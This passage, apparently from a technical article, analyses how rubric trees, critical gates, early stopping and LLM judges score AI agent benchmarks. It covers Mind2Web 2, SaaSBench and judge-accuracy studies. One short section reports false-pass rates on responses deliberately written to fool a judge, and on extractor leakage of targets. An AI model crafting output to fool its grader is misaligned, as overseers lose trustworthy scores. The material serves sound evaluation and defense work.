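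1 − w(j) < t, which is the same as w(j) > 1 − t

With weights that sum to 1 and a pass mark of 0.7, failing one item guarantees an overall fail only if that item's weight is above 0.3. At most three items can have such a weight, because four would add up to more than 1.2. Three would leave less than 0.1 for the rest of the rubric. At a pass mark of 0.5, only one item can guarantee a fail, and at 0.9, up to nine can.

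In a tree, the effective weight is the one to compare with 1 − t. The museum's opening day has an effective weight of 1/3 in the ungated tree, so a plan for a closed museum can score at most 0.67 and always fails at a threshold of 0.7. The return train has only 1/6, so a plan with no usable return train can score as much as 0.83, and the answer in the example passes with 0.72. The author would have to assign more than 0.9 of the total weight to A, b1 and b2 to give each of them a veto by weight alone. In the gated tree, a failure of either train removes half of the score, so the answer can't reach 0.7. The costs and the phone number still make up the other half.

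This kind of veto affects only the pass/fail decision. If the benchmark reports average scores, a plan for a closed museum can still contribute 0.67 to the average. An item could bring the score to zero by itself only if it carried all the weight, and then the other items would have no effect on the score.

Penalties are not subject to the same limit. If the positive points total P, a fault that deducts p points reduces an otherwise perfect answer to 1 − p/P. The fault ensures a fail if p/P is greater than 1 − t. This condition has the same form as the one for positive items, but any number of faults can meet it because penalties don't have to share a fixed total. A list with 30 positive points could include ten different faults with penalties of 10 points each, and any one of them would bring a perfect answer down to 0.67. An author with a flat list and many essential requirements can therefore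 write them as faults, such as "sends the user to a museum that is closed". To guarantee a score of zero, a penalty must be at least as large as P. HealthBench limits each criterion's penalty to 10 points, so a single fault can guarantee zero only if the positive points total 10 or fewer.

### Partial credit below a critical node

In the *Mind2Web 2* formula, a critical child must score exactly 1 or its parent scores 0. A critical node with non-critical children can therefore earn partial credit and still reduce its parent's score to 0. Suppose the user of the day-trip plan is short of money, so the author marks C as critical but leaves c1 and c2 non-critical, expecting an answer with one correct cost to get half the credit for C. If only the fare is wrong, C scores 0.5 and the whole plan scores 0 instead of 0.33. A wrong fare then has the same effect as a wrong opening day for the museum,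 even though the tree labels the fare non-critical.

Descriptions of the rule differ on this point. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the parent scores 0 if a critical child scores 0, and receives the average of its non-critical children only if every critical child scores 1. This doesn't cover a critical child that scores 0.5. According to the developer notes in the *Mind2Web 2* repository, the parent scores 0 if any critical child fails, but the notes don't define failure for a node with partial credit.

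Closing the gate only at 0 would create the opposite problem. C's score of 0.5 would pass the gate, and because critical scores don't enter the average, the plan would score (3 × 0 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.25 whether the fare was right or wrong.

It is better not to put a non-critical node anywhere below a critical one. The sample script for the LLaVA task in *Mind2Web 2* follows this rule, since its only non-critical leaves, the links to the authors' profiles, sit under non-critical nodes. Rubric authors can have a program reject any tree that breaks the rule before grading starts. If everything below a critical node is also critical, the node can score only 0 or 1, so the gate can't mishandle a partial score.

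The rubric writer should split a node when only part of it is essential. For the user who is short of money, "the trip costs no more than the budget" can be a critical leaf directly under the root, while the exact ticket price and fare stay in a non-critical node. A wrong fare would then reduce the score to zero only if the true cost exceeded the budget.

The published formula gives zero, but the notes are vague enough to allow another result, so anyone who reuses the released toolkit should test it on a small tree with this fault before relying on the scores.

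### Scoring a sequence

The published formula has no case for sequential nodes, and neither the paper nor the developer notes give a rule for scoring them. The natural reading is that every child after the first failure scores 0 and the ordinary formula then applies. This matches the half credit in the two-step example that Xie and colleagues give to the model that writes the trees.

The LLaVA script shows how this works in a larger tree. Its root is a sequence of two non-critical steps: the details of the software change, then its five authors. Suppose an answer identifies the change correctly, with its date and a supporting page, but gives only three of the five authors, each with a profile link. The first step scores 1 and the second 0.6, so the answer scores 0.8. If the answer identifies the wrong change, the first step scores 0, the second is skipped, and the total is 0 even if all five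 names are right.

According to the script's comments, the steps are non-critical to allow partial scores. If both steps had been critical, the two missing authors would have reduced the total from 0.8 to 0, which is the problem described above.

The script also always divides the total of the author scores by five. It takes the first five authors in the answer and, if there are fewer, adds empty places that fail, so an answer with one correct author and link gets 0.2 for that step. Without the empty places, that answer would get full marks because the program would average over only one author. Any tree for a request such as "find five" needs the same precaution. The script doesn't penalize extra names, so five correct authors followed by three invented ones would still get full marks.

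It is unclear whether a partial score counts as a failure in a sequence. Suppose the first of two steps scores 0.5 and the second would score 1. If any score below 1 stops the sequence, the parent scores (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. If only a 0 stops it, the parent scores 0.75. The sample script fits both rules because its first step can score only 0 or 1. Which rule is better depends on what the first step got wrong. If the first step asks for a hotel's name and star rating and the second asks for its address, the address should score 0 when the name is wrong, but not when only the rating is wrong. A rubric writer can remove the ambiguity by making the first step a single leaf that contains only what the second step needs.

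### Gate-and-score

The gate and the quality score in *Agents' Last Exam*, which Sun and colleagues released in June 2026, combine in a simple product:

s = g × q

The value g is 1 if the output passes the gate and 0 if it doesn't, and q is a quality score from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to a *Mind2Web 2* node with one critical leaf and one non-critical child. The main difference is that q can come from a continuous measurement, such as a distance in millimetres, as well as from yes-or-no verdicts.

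In the cutting-machine task, PowerMill, a commercial program for planning such work, checks whether the tool would collide with anything or cut into the part where it shouldn't. If it would, the score is 0. Otherwise, as Sun and colleagues describe, the grader simulates the cutting and uses 10,000 sample points to compare the resulting surface with a hidden reference model:

q = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2.0 mm)

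If 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm and 95% are within 2.0 mm, then q = 0.56 + 0.285 = 0.845.

The two weights overlap, because every point within 0.3 mm is also within 2.0 mm and earns both. A point within 0.3 mm therefore earns full credit, a point that is off by between 0.3 and 2.0 mm earns 0.3, and any other point earns nothing. A part whose entire surface is 1 mm out would score 0.30, although a customer who needed a precise fit would probably reject it. Anyone who uses overlapping bands should work out what each band earns before choosing the weights.

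Sun and colleagues use the gate to stop agents from earning credit for output that is only superficially close to the target. The gate makes sense here because a collision could break the tool or the machine. But a gate protects only against the failures it checks for. Instructions that never brought the tool into contact with the metal would cause no collision, and the uncut block might share some flat faces with the finished part. Rejecting that output would require another check, such as whether the machine removed any material.

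Other gates in the benchmark check whether the output is in a gradable format. One radiology task has nine chest X-rays, each with two proposed outlines of a possible area of collapsed lung. The agent chooses the better outline for each X-ray and writes its decisions and conclusions in three tables. Each table has its own gates, which reject a missing file, a malformed heading or a value outside the permitted list. One agent produced all three tables and scored 0.333, the score that one correct table out of three would give.

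These format gates are easier to automate than a judgement of importance, but they can be harsher than the user would be, since a doctor could still read a table with a misspelt heading. The rule is fair if another program has to read the file, or if the task states the required format, as this one does. Giving each of the three tables its own gate, like giving each piece of furniture its own branch, also prevents one bad heading from cancelling the credit for two correct files.

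Format gates can also be very easy to pass. In an animation task, the agent must make a character reproduce the movements in a reference video. The gates require the two output files and a character that moves. One agent passed them and scored 0.43 with a preview of about 4 seconds, although the reference lasted about 13.6 seconds. The movement was also weaker than in the reference, because the agent had reduced it to avoid distorting the character. Whether 0.43 is too generous depends on the user. An animator might be able to build on the finished skeleton, but someone who needed the complete clip would have to start again. If the complete clip is needed, the rubric's author should add a critical check on its length.

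## Stopping early: which checks can be skipped and at what cost

Once a critical item fails, its siblings cannot affect their parent's score, so a grader can skip them. This is short-circuiting in the strict sense. Three other practices are also called "short-circuiting" or "early stopping", but they can change the result.

| Practice | Why the grader stops | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping after a critical failure | The parent's score is already 0 | None |
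| Failing the later steps of a sequence | The rubric treats them as dependent on the failed step | Can lower it |
| Skipping a branch that looks fine | The judge guesses that nothing in it has failed | Missed failures raise it |
| Ending repeated calls on one leaf | Enough calls agree | None or small, depending on the rule |

### Skipping after a critical failure

To save time and money, *Mind2Web 2* by default skips any check that a critical failure has already made irrelevant. Skipping these checks doesn't change the score, even when the judge is wrong. If the judge misreads the museum's website and fails the opening day, the day-trip plan scores zero whether or not the judge goes on to check the trains.

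Critical children should run before non-critical ones. Only a failed critical check can make the other verdicts irrelevant, so running a non-critical check first risks producing a verdict that won't count. In the day-trip tree, the grader checks the opening day first and skips the other five if that check fails.

If several critical checks share a gate and their failures are independent, the cheapest order on average is by increasing c/p, where c is a check's cost and p is the probability that it fails. To see why, take two neighbouring checks, i and then j. The grader reaches j only if i passes, so the pair costs c(i) + (1 − p(i)) × c(j) on average. In the other order it costs c(j) + (1 − p(j)) × c(i). The first expression is smaller when

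c(i)/p(i) < c(j)/p(j)

Swapping two neighbouring checks doesn't affect the others, because the chance of getting past both is the same in either order. So if an order breaks the rule, swapping some pair of neighbouring checks reduces the grading work.

Suppose three critical checks cost 1, 2 and 10 units and fail with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Their ratios of cost to failure probability are 10, 5 and 20, so the second check should run first and the third last.

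| Order | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Second, first, third | 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.54 × 10 = 8.0 |
| Third, first, second | 10 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 11.4 |
| All three, with no skipping | 13 |

Answers fail the third check most often, but it uses too many units to run first. Skipping saves units only when an answer fails a check. An answer that passes all three, as 27% do here, uses 13 units in any order. Skipping therefore saves less as answers improve. If every failure probability halves, the best order uses 10.4 units on average instead of 8.0.

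The grading script for the LLaVA task starts with the checks that need the least computation. A line of ordinary code tests whether the answer gives an ID and a source. A model then compares the ID with the stored one, and a model reads the cited web page only after that comparison. The script also skips two model calls for each author missing from the answer, because an empty entry fails the test for a name, which needs no model call.

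Failures are often related, in which case p should be the failure rate among answers that passed the earlier checks. For example, a check of a restaurant's address may fail often overall but almost never when the name is right. After the name check, its ratio is therefore very high, and it belongs near the end. The rubric writer can estimate these rates by running every check on a small batch of answers.

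Far fewer checks can be skipped when a grader gives partial credit, because every result still counts. *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can build complete business web applications, and its grader applies the same principle within each check. A check is a chain of small steps, such as logging in and requesting a page. An all-or-nothing check stops at the first failed step, while one that gives partial credit runs to the end.

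In an ungated tree, the grader can skip checks only if it needs a pass/fail decision and no score. In the ungated day-trip tree with a pass mark of 0.7, it can stop once the check on the museum's opening day fails, because the plan can no longer pass. It can also stop once the plan has earned 0.7. In both cases, the benchmark loses the exact score and can't report an average.

### Failing the later steps of a sequence

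In a log file, a sequential node looks much like a closed gate because the later checks don't run, but in a sequential node those checks could have passed. In the paper-and-email task from *Mind2Web 2*, a system that finds the wrong paper may still give the correct email address for that paper's author. The address gets no credit because the user wanted to reach someone else. A grader that runs every check, for example during an audit, must still score these later steps as zero, or the totals will rise just because more checks ran.

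The rule denies credit for correct work when a later step doesn't depend on the earlier mistake. Suppose the answer names the wrong paper, an earlier one by the same first author, but gives the correct address. The user can write to the right person, but the answer scores 0. If the two steps were independent and non-critical, it would score 0.5.

Stopping early loses more credit in the LLaVA script, because the date is a critical part of its first step. An answer with the right change and all five authors but a date that is one day off scores 0 for that step, and the script never checks the authors, even though they depend only on the ID. If the ID were the first step, and the date and the authors were separate non-critical parts of the second, the same answer would score (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

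A dependency graph avoids this problem because each check is linked only to the checks it depends on. SaaSBench has 5,370 checks joined by 6,167 such links, and a check runs only if all its prerequisites have passed. A prerequisite passes if it scores anything above zero. This rule is lenient, since a step that completes only one-tenth of its work doesn't block the checks that depend on it.

Checks that SaaSBench skips for this reason score 0, and their points stay in the total. Ren and colleagues write that this avoids penalising a basic error again in every later check. This holds for diagnosis, because the log shows one root cause, but the agent still loses the points for every dependent check. This is fair for an application that never starts, because nobody can use any of it. It is harsher on an agent that writes sound billing code behind a broken login page, because a developer might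 get the billing working in ten minutes.

### Skipping branches that look fine

A tree can also save calls if the judge looks at the broad criteria first and opens only the branches where something seems wrong. The grader then counts every leaf in an unopened branch as satisfied without checking it.

Qian and colleagues tested this with answers whose faults they knew. They grouped the expert criteria for their 1,500 requests into trees by hand and corrected each reference answer until it met every criterion. They then made small edits so that chosen leaves would fail, for example by removing a safety warning or changing a fact. They kept an edited answer only if those leaves failed and all the others still passed. This gave 1,498 answers with one failed leaf, 1,482 with several in one branch and 1,409 with failed leaves in different branches.

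Two judges looked for the broken leaves under three conditions. In the first, they judged every leaf on its own. In the second, they chose suspicious branches and judged only the leaves inside them. In the third, they judged every leaf while also seeing the broader criteria above it. A judge's answer counted as correct only if it listed all the broken leaves and no others.

| Judge | Broken leaves | Every leaf alone | Suspicious branches only | Every leaf with its path |
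|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA | One | 26.84% | 26.78% | 30.77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA | Several, one branch | 11.67% | 10.73% | 12.21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA | Several branches | 23.92% | 16.44% | 28.18% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | One | 33.91% | 32.35% | 37.25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Several, one branch | 14.17% | 13.73% | 16.46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Several branches | 40.60% | 38.45% | 41.94% |

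Skipping branches lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, though four of the drops were under two points, including one of only 0.06. The large loss came with the DeepSeek judge when the faults were in several branches, probably because the judge then has to open every faulty branch. If it opens each of three faulty branches with an independent probability of 0.8, it opens all three with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. The Llama judge lost only 2.15 points on the same answers, so the loss depends heavily on the judge.

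Showing the judge the full path raised accuracy in all six comparisons. Qian and colleagues attribute the gain to the meaning of the broader criteria, and tested this by replacing those criteria with unrelated ones from the same depth. With faults in several branches, the replacement lowered the DeepSeek judge's accuracy by about two points in each of two random samples, less than half of its 4.26-point gain. With a single fault, it made almost no difference to that judge. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the longer prompt or the changed format. Still, including the path takes little extra computation and did no harm in these tests.

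Exact-match accuracy is a strict measure, because one missed leaf counts as much as ten. It also doesn't show how many judge calls were saved by skipping, so someone with a very large tree might still accept the loss in accuracy. But the errors from this kind of skipping all raise the score. In a gated tree, skipping one branch that contains a failed critical leaf can raise the score from zero to full marks.

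A grader can safely skip leaf checks only when the result of a broader check logically determines theirs. If an answer names no car park, both parking leaves fail and the judge needn't check them. An impression that the parking advice seems fine doesn't establish that either leaf passes. A grader that has to skip checks based on impressions should grade a random sample of the skipped branches and count the failures, which at least shows how much undeserved credit skipping gives.

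### Repeating a call until the verdict is settled

A judge can give different verdicts when asked twice about the same leaf. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) attributes this to the random sampling language models use to produce text. Many graders therefore call the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Using the same number of calls for every leaf is wasteful, because the verdicts may all agree on one leaf and differ on the next. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* instead gives more calls to the items whose scores vary most.

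The simplest stopping rule is the majority lock. The grader sets a maximum number of calls, B, and stops as soon as one verdict has more than B/2 votes. With a maximum of five, it stops at three matching votes. The remaining calls can't reverse the majority, so the verdict is the same as if the grader had made all B calls. If the judge passes a leaf in 90% of calls, the grader makes 3.3 calls on average instead of five.

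*From Discovery to Decision* (2026) measured how many calls early stopping saved on 2,000 multiple-choice cases, with a maximum of 16 calls each. The majority lock used 12.4 calls on average, a saving of 22.3%, and changed no results. Stopping once the leading answer can't lose its place saved 28.4%, also without changing any results. Rules that stop when the lead is only very likely to hold saved 37% to 41% but changed 0.30% to 0.45% of the results.

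These figures don't carry over directly to yes-or-no verdicts. With only two options, an answer that can't lose its lead is one with more than half the votes, so the two exact rules become the same. That rule needs at least nine of the 16 votes, so it saves at most 44% of them. A judge that is nearly unanimous on most leaves would come close to this limit.

Other rules set a tolerated error and have no fixed number of calls. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, study a grader that updates the probability of each verdict after every reply and stops when the chance of being wrong falls below a chosen level. Suppose that pass and fail are equally likely at the start and that each reply is right with probability 0.8. If one verdict leads by d votes, the odds in its favour are

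(0.8/0.2)^d = 4^d

A lead of two gives odds of 16 to 1, or an error probability of 1/17, about 5.9%. A lead of three gives 64 to 1, or about 1.5%. If the error limit is 5%, the grader therefore stops at a lead of three, which takes 4.8 calls on average. A majority vote with a fixed number of calls would need 11 to match the 1.5% error rate. Li and colleagues prove that when each reply carries very little information, the best fixed plan needs four times as many calls as the best sequential one.

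The guarantee assumes that the grader knows the judge's accuracy and that the replies are independent, and neither assumption is safe here. A judge that is guessing on some leaf will also reach a lead of three, after nine calls on average, and the formula will then give an error rate of 1.5% when the true rate is 50%. Limiting the number of calls helps, provided that the grader records any leaf that reaches the limit as unresolved.

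The independence assumption is the more serious problem. If a judge misunderstands a criterion, it will probably misunderstand it again on the next call. Changing the judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident errors by one model and put the same questions to three LLM judges. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. More votes would have made most of those wrong verdicts look more certain.

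Most stopping rules guarantee less than a correct verdict. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for certifying that an answer is the one a model would give most often, and states that this differs from certifying that the answer is correct. The probability of a false certificate stays below a set limit even if the user checks after every call and stops at will. Repeating a call also doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds that a judge can become more consistent across repeated calls while becoming less consistent across rewordings of the same question. An author limited to five calls might do better to spread them over several wordings.

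A grader needs human labels to limit its error against human judgement. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses a labelled set to choose the maximum uncertainty at which a judge may give a verdict. A judge above that threshold first searches the web for more evidence, and if its uncertainty is still too high, it passes the case to a person. With high probability, the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives stays below a chosen level, but some leaves come back without a verdict.

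*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) also uses labelled examples, but to decide which of several judges to call. The method stops adding judges when the next one would reduce the error on the labelled set by less than a threshold. On a set of safety questions, it used 2.3 calls per item on average and had a mean squared error of 0.109, against 0.107 for the best method that called all seven judges. On a large set of human preferences between chatbot answers, a plain panel of all seven did worse than the best single judge. The threshold doesn't limit the error of any one verdict, but in practice the method may save more than carefully repeating one judge.

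### What skipping does to the data

A skipped leaf has an unknown result, and recording it as a failure distorts any later analysis of which criteria systems fail most often. Suppose a grader applies two critical checks to 100 answers in a fixed order and skips the second check for any answer that fails the first. Sixty answers pass the first check, and 45 of those pass the second. If the 40 skipped answers count as failures, the second criterion has a pass rate of 45%. If they are left out, the rate is 45/60, or 75%. The true rate for all 100 answers could be anything from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the 40 would have passed. The 75% figure is probably too high, since answers that fail one check tend to be worse in other ways.

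The ordering rule makes this worse for expensive checks, which tend to come last. In the example with three checks, the third runs only on the 54% of answers that passed the other two. One remedy is to turn skipping off for a random tenth of the answers and compute the pass rates from those, which raises the average cost from 8.0 to 8.5 units. *Mind2Web 2* turned skipping off entirely when a person checked its judge's verdicts, so that the comparison would include every leaf.

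The SaaSBench results show how easily skipped checks can be mistaken for failures. The grader reports separate scores for six aspects of the software and counts a skipped check as 0 in each. The best agent in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, scored 22.76 out of 100 for deployment but only 2.66 for quality. Ren and colleagues conclude that agents lack code organisation and attention to unusual cases. They may be right, but many quality checks could have scored 0 without running, because the application never ran stably in 63.5% of a sample of 480 units of functionality from two agents. The scores don't distinguish these checks from ones that ran and failed.

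A verdict can also be missing because the judge call failed, for example during an outage. SaaSBench removes the affected leaf from both the points earned and the points available, so that the agent isn't penalized for the grader's failure. Suppose a task has 100 points, 20 of which depend on the judge, and the agent earns 40 of the other 80. The table shows the result if every judge call fails.

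| Points the judge would have given | Score with all verdicts | Score with missing leaves removed | Score with missing leaves at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 45% | 50% | 40% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 18 of 20 | 58% | 50% | 40% |

Removing the leaves is equivalent to assuming that the agent would have done as well on them as on everything else. The score rises if the agent would have done worse on them, and falls if it would have done better. In SaaSBench the judge grades things like page layout and code organisation. Agents score lowest on quality, so a judge outage would probably raise most scores. The effect should usually be small, because only about 7% of the checks use the judge. Ren and colleagues also log the points removed and publish a second score that leaves out the judge.

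Under these rules, a failed judge call can still lower the agent's score. A check runs only if its prerequisites passed, and a check whose judge call failed hasn't passed. The grader therefore skips any checks that depend on it and scores them 0, with their points still in the total. No check that uses an LLM judge should be a prerequisite unless the grader treats a failed call differently from a failed check.

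Removing a leaf is riskier in a gated tree. The day-trip plan with no usable return train and a wrong fare scored 0.33. If the call about the phone number had failed, removing that leaf would give (3 × 0 + 2 × 0.5)/5 = 0.20, between the 0.17 for a wrong number and the 0.33 for a right one. If the call about the museum's opening day had failed, removing that leaf would give 0.33, as though the museum were open, while counting the leaf as failed would give 0. An average of the other leaves cannot replace a missing critical verdict, so the grader should repeat the call. If that fails too, it should report the score as unresolved, with 0 and 0.33 as the possible values.

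## Having a language model judge the leaves

To judge a leaf, a grader finds the relevant statement in the answer, gathers the evidence for it, asks a model a yes-or-no question and reads the verdict from the reply. Published accuracy figures for this process range from under 80% to 99%. Some of this variation comes from how graders carry out the steps, but much of it comes from how the studies measured accuracy.

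### From answer to verdict

*Mind2Web 2* splits judging between an Extractor and a Verifier, both of which call o4-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI. Suppose a user wants a wardrobe for under $200, and the answer recommends one at $179 with a link to the shop's page.

The Extractor receives the task, the whole answer and a list of fields to fill in, such as the wardrobe's name, price and link. It has to copy these from the answer and leave a field empty if the answer doesn't contain it. It may add a missing "http://" to a link, but it may not infer a link. Without that rule, the Extractor could supply a working link to the shop's website from its training data, and the answer would get credit for a source it didn't cite.

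The grader also needs the cited pages. Because pages change, the team saved the text and a screenshot of each one before grading began. When a site blocked the download, a person could open the page and save it by hand.

The Verifier then checks two claims. The first, that $179 is under $200, doesn't depend on the page, so the model gets only the claim, the task and the answer. For the second, that the wardrobe costs $179, it also gets the page's text and screenshot. It may ignore small spelling differences, but it must reject the claim if the page is irrelevant or won't load. It gives a reason for each decision, and the program records a 1 or a 0. If the page shows $219, the first check passes and the second fails.

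Each claim must be checkable on a single page, so a statement that combines facts from two pages can't be a leaf. If an answer cites several pages for one claim, one supporting page is enough, even if another page contradicts the claim.

Sometimes the program can't read a verdict from the reply. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading toolkit that has the judge return a structured record with a verdict and a sentence or two of explanation. The judge can also return "cannot assess", which the rubric's author can count as a failure, give partial credit or leave out of the score. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) replaced unreadable replies with random verdicts in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* This is fair when comparing judges, but a grader in real use should repeat the call, as with any missing verdict.

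A very small judge's written verdict can fail to reflect relevant information in the model's internal activations. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of getting a verdict on science answers from Qwen3-1.7B. They used macro F1, which weighs performance on passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 1. Written verdicts scored 0.44, the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" scored 0.45, and a simple classifier applied to the activations scored 0.84.

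The classifier had an advantage because the team trained it on verdicts from GPT-4o, which also supplied the reference verdicts for the test. Training the small model itself on GPT-4o's verdicts raised its written score to 0.71. Both results measure how well a small model imitates GPT-4o. In a manual check of 600 verdicts from a companion data set, GPT-4o agreed with a human 90.9% of the time after weighting, and most disagreements concerned softer criteria such as clarity and completeness.

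### What the judge can see

A PaperBench submission is often too long for the judge to read in full. PaperBench therefore has the judge rank the files by relevance and then shows it only the top ten, along with the paper, the whole rubric and the leaf being graded. For some papers, the judge also gets reference notes that the agents never see. If the file that shows a criterion is met falls outside the top ten, the judge will probably reject the criterion. This error is a false fail, and the opposite error, accepting a criterion that the submission doesn't meet, is a false pass.

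Another approach is to give the judge tools to look for evidence itself. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For all but the web search tasks, the team recreated the computer as the agent had left it, so the judge could open documents and run queries.

With tools, GPT-5 mini's average F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains were largest on PowerPoint tasks, at 31 points for GPT-5 mini and 25 for DeepSeek-V3.2, probably because it's hard to tell from a record of clicks how the finished slide looks. On search tasks adapted from *Mind2Web 2*, the gains were 7 and 19 points. More reasoning didn't always help. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 with medium effort but only 73.8 with high effort.

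These scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that passed every attempt would score 67 if half the attempts were good. This version of F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that are right with the share of good attempts that it passes, and gives no direct credit for correct rejections. Using a stronger model can also raise the score as much as adding tools, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without any.

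*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng et al., 2025) found no gain from letting a judge interact with the web applications it was grading. For each of 654 pairs of applications built for the same request, judges picked the better one or called a tie. One judge clicked through each application to run the tests in a rubric tree, and it matched the experts' choice 60.6% of the time. GPT-4.1, working from the code and a screenshot, matched it 60.9% of the time when it scored each application separately and 70.3% when it compared the two directly. Human judges reached 84.6%.

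The clicking judge was a chain of models that planned, acted and summarised, so mistakes accumulated. It also tended to report working features as broken because it couldn't operate them. *AJ-Bench* is the better test of tools, since it compares the same model with and without them. Tools help most with leaves about things the record doesn't show, provided the judge can use them competently.

### Grouping and wording the questions

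With one call per leaf, the judge rereads the answer for every criterion. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on research reports, each verdict cost about 4 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.7 cents with Gemini 3 Flash. Putting the whole rubric in one call is cheaper, but the judge's impression on one criterion may influence its verdict on the next.

Peng and colleagues used six models to measure how much accuracy is lost when one call grades several criteria. On research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), grouping criteria raised or lowered accuracy only slightly. On records of coding agents' work, which average 49,400 tokens, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. A rubric author could reasonably group the minor leaves for a short report but give each critical leaf its own call.

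The same study compared the standard instructions with a strict version, which requires a criterion to be met explicitly and completely, and a flexible version, which accepts equivalent wording. On coding records, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B gained 8.5 under the strict version, but Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, but Kimi was the strongest of the six models on coding records and had the second-largest change under the strict version.

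The test was also small, with about 169 coding criteria, of which agents had probably failed about 29. The score, balanced accuracy, averages the judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria within each of four categories, then averages the categories. If the failure rate was the same in every category, planning had about three failures, and changing the verdict on one of them could move the overall score by four points. These results are a reason to try several wordings on labelled examples, but they don't show which wording is best.

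Adding worked examples to the prompt helped a little in *Autorubric*. On 819 verdicts about students' chemistry answers, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human graders 78.0% of the time without examples and 80.7% with five. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but introduced errors in 32 that had been correct.

### Yes-or-no verdicts and grades

With graded verdicts, a judge can record that an explanation is good but incomplete instead of having to pass or fail it. However, judges often disagree about the exact grade. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference on 87% of yes-or-no verdicts about factual accuracy. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it favoured the ends of the scale and matched the exact grade only 38% to 58% of the time, although it was within one step in 85% to 93% of cases.

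This comparison doesn't prove that binary verdicts are more reliable. An exact match is harder to get by chance with four options than with two, and the only binary criterion was also the most factual one. The case for binary leaves in a tree is more practical, because a gate needs a clear pass or fail, and an author who wants to reward an incomplete explanation can usually split the criterion into two leaves. Where that isn't possible, a middle grade is reasonable. Yu and colleagues let their judge award 0, 0.5 or 1 on criteria that need interpretation.

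### Replacing the judge with code

The Verifier in *Mind2Web 2* handles even simple arithmetic, and its instructions include "1+1=2" as an example of a claim to check. Ordinary code would do the arithmetic with less compute and without error, but it can't easily find the relevant number in a page of prose.

Yu and colleagues combine code checks with model judging in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, released in May 2026. If a criterion is tagged with a type of value, such as a time, a list or a position in an image, a model extracts that value from the response and code compares it with the target. If a criterion has no tag, a model judges it against a written reference. In their test set of questions about images, 61% of criteria were checked by code. The share would probably be lower for research reports.

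The code has to check a value that appears in the response. If an author asks the extractor whether the response "correctly describes the man's hat" and has code check that the reply is "true", the model still makes the whole judgement.

The extractor never receives the target. If the right answer is 14:30 and the response never gives a time, an extractor given "14:30" may copy it into the empty field, and the code will then find a perfect match. The extractor and the judge don't receive the image either, because a model could work out the answer from it.

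The team tested these precautions on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 faulty ones that language models helped write. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary responses and the false-pass rate on each kind of faulty response.

| Setup | Accuracy, ordinary responses | False passes: no final answer | False passes: irrelevant | False passes: wrong but plausible | False passes: written to fool the judge |
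|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Unlimited exposure, including the target | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No code check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changes, so a standard accuracy test would miss the benefit. The differences on faulty responses are modest, and with 250 responses of each kind, the smallest may be due to chance. But the precautions add little overhead, and false passes are especially harmful in training. Even with every precaution, 18% of the verdicts on deliberately deceptive responses were false passes. The reference verdicts came from a vote among several models, so any mistake that most of those models shared affects these figures.

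### How accurate the judges are

The highest figure comes from *Mind2Web 2*. The evaluator who had approved 15 of its trees and knew those tasks well checked 720 verdicts on 30 answers to them. The team left out complete failures because they are easy to grade. The evaluator disagreed with the grader on 35 verdicts. A developer of the graders then reviewed these with the evaluator and concluded that the evaluator had been wrong on 27.

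The Verifier had been too strict or too lenient in three of the other eight cases. In four, the download had missed a collapsed section of a web page that contained the evidence. In the last, two cited pages gave different years, but the team didn't count this as an error because its rules require only one supporting page. That left seven errors in 720 verdicts, or 99.03% accuracy.

The raw agreement was 95.1%, so the higher figure depends on the developer's rulings. The developer had an interest in the result and knew which verdict was the grader's. If the evaluator had been right in nine of the 27 cases, accuracy would have been 97.8%. Nobody rechecked the 685 verdicts on which the grader and the evaluator agreed, so any mistake they shared counts as correct. Still, 95% is a strong result for a small model from 2025.

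Starace and colleagues tested judges on partial replications of five papers, after grading each leaf of the replications by hand. Their o3-mini judge was right on 83% of leaves and had an F1 of 0.83, against 0.49 for random guessing. The larger o1 had an F1 of 0.84 but cost $830 per paper instead of $66, and GPT-4o had an F1 of only 0.73. All three models date from early 2025 or before.

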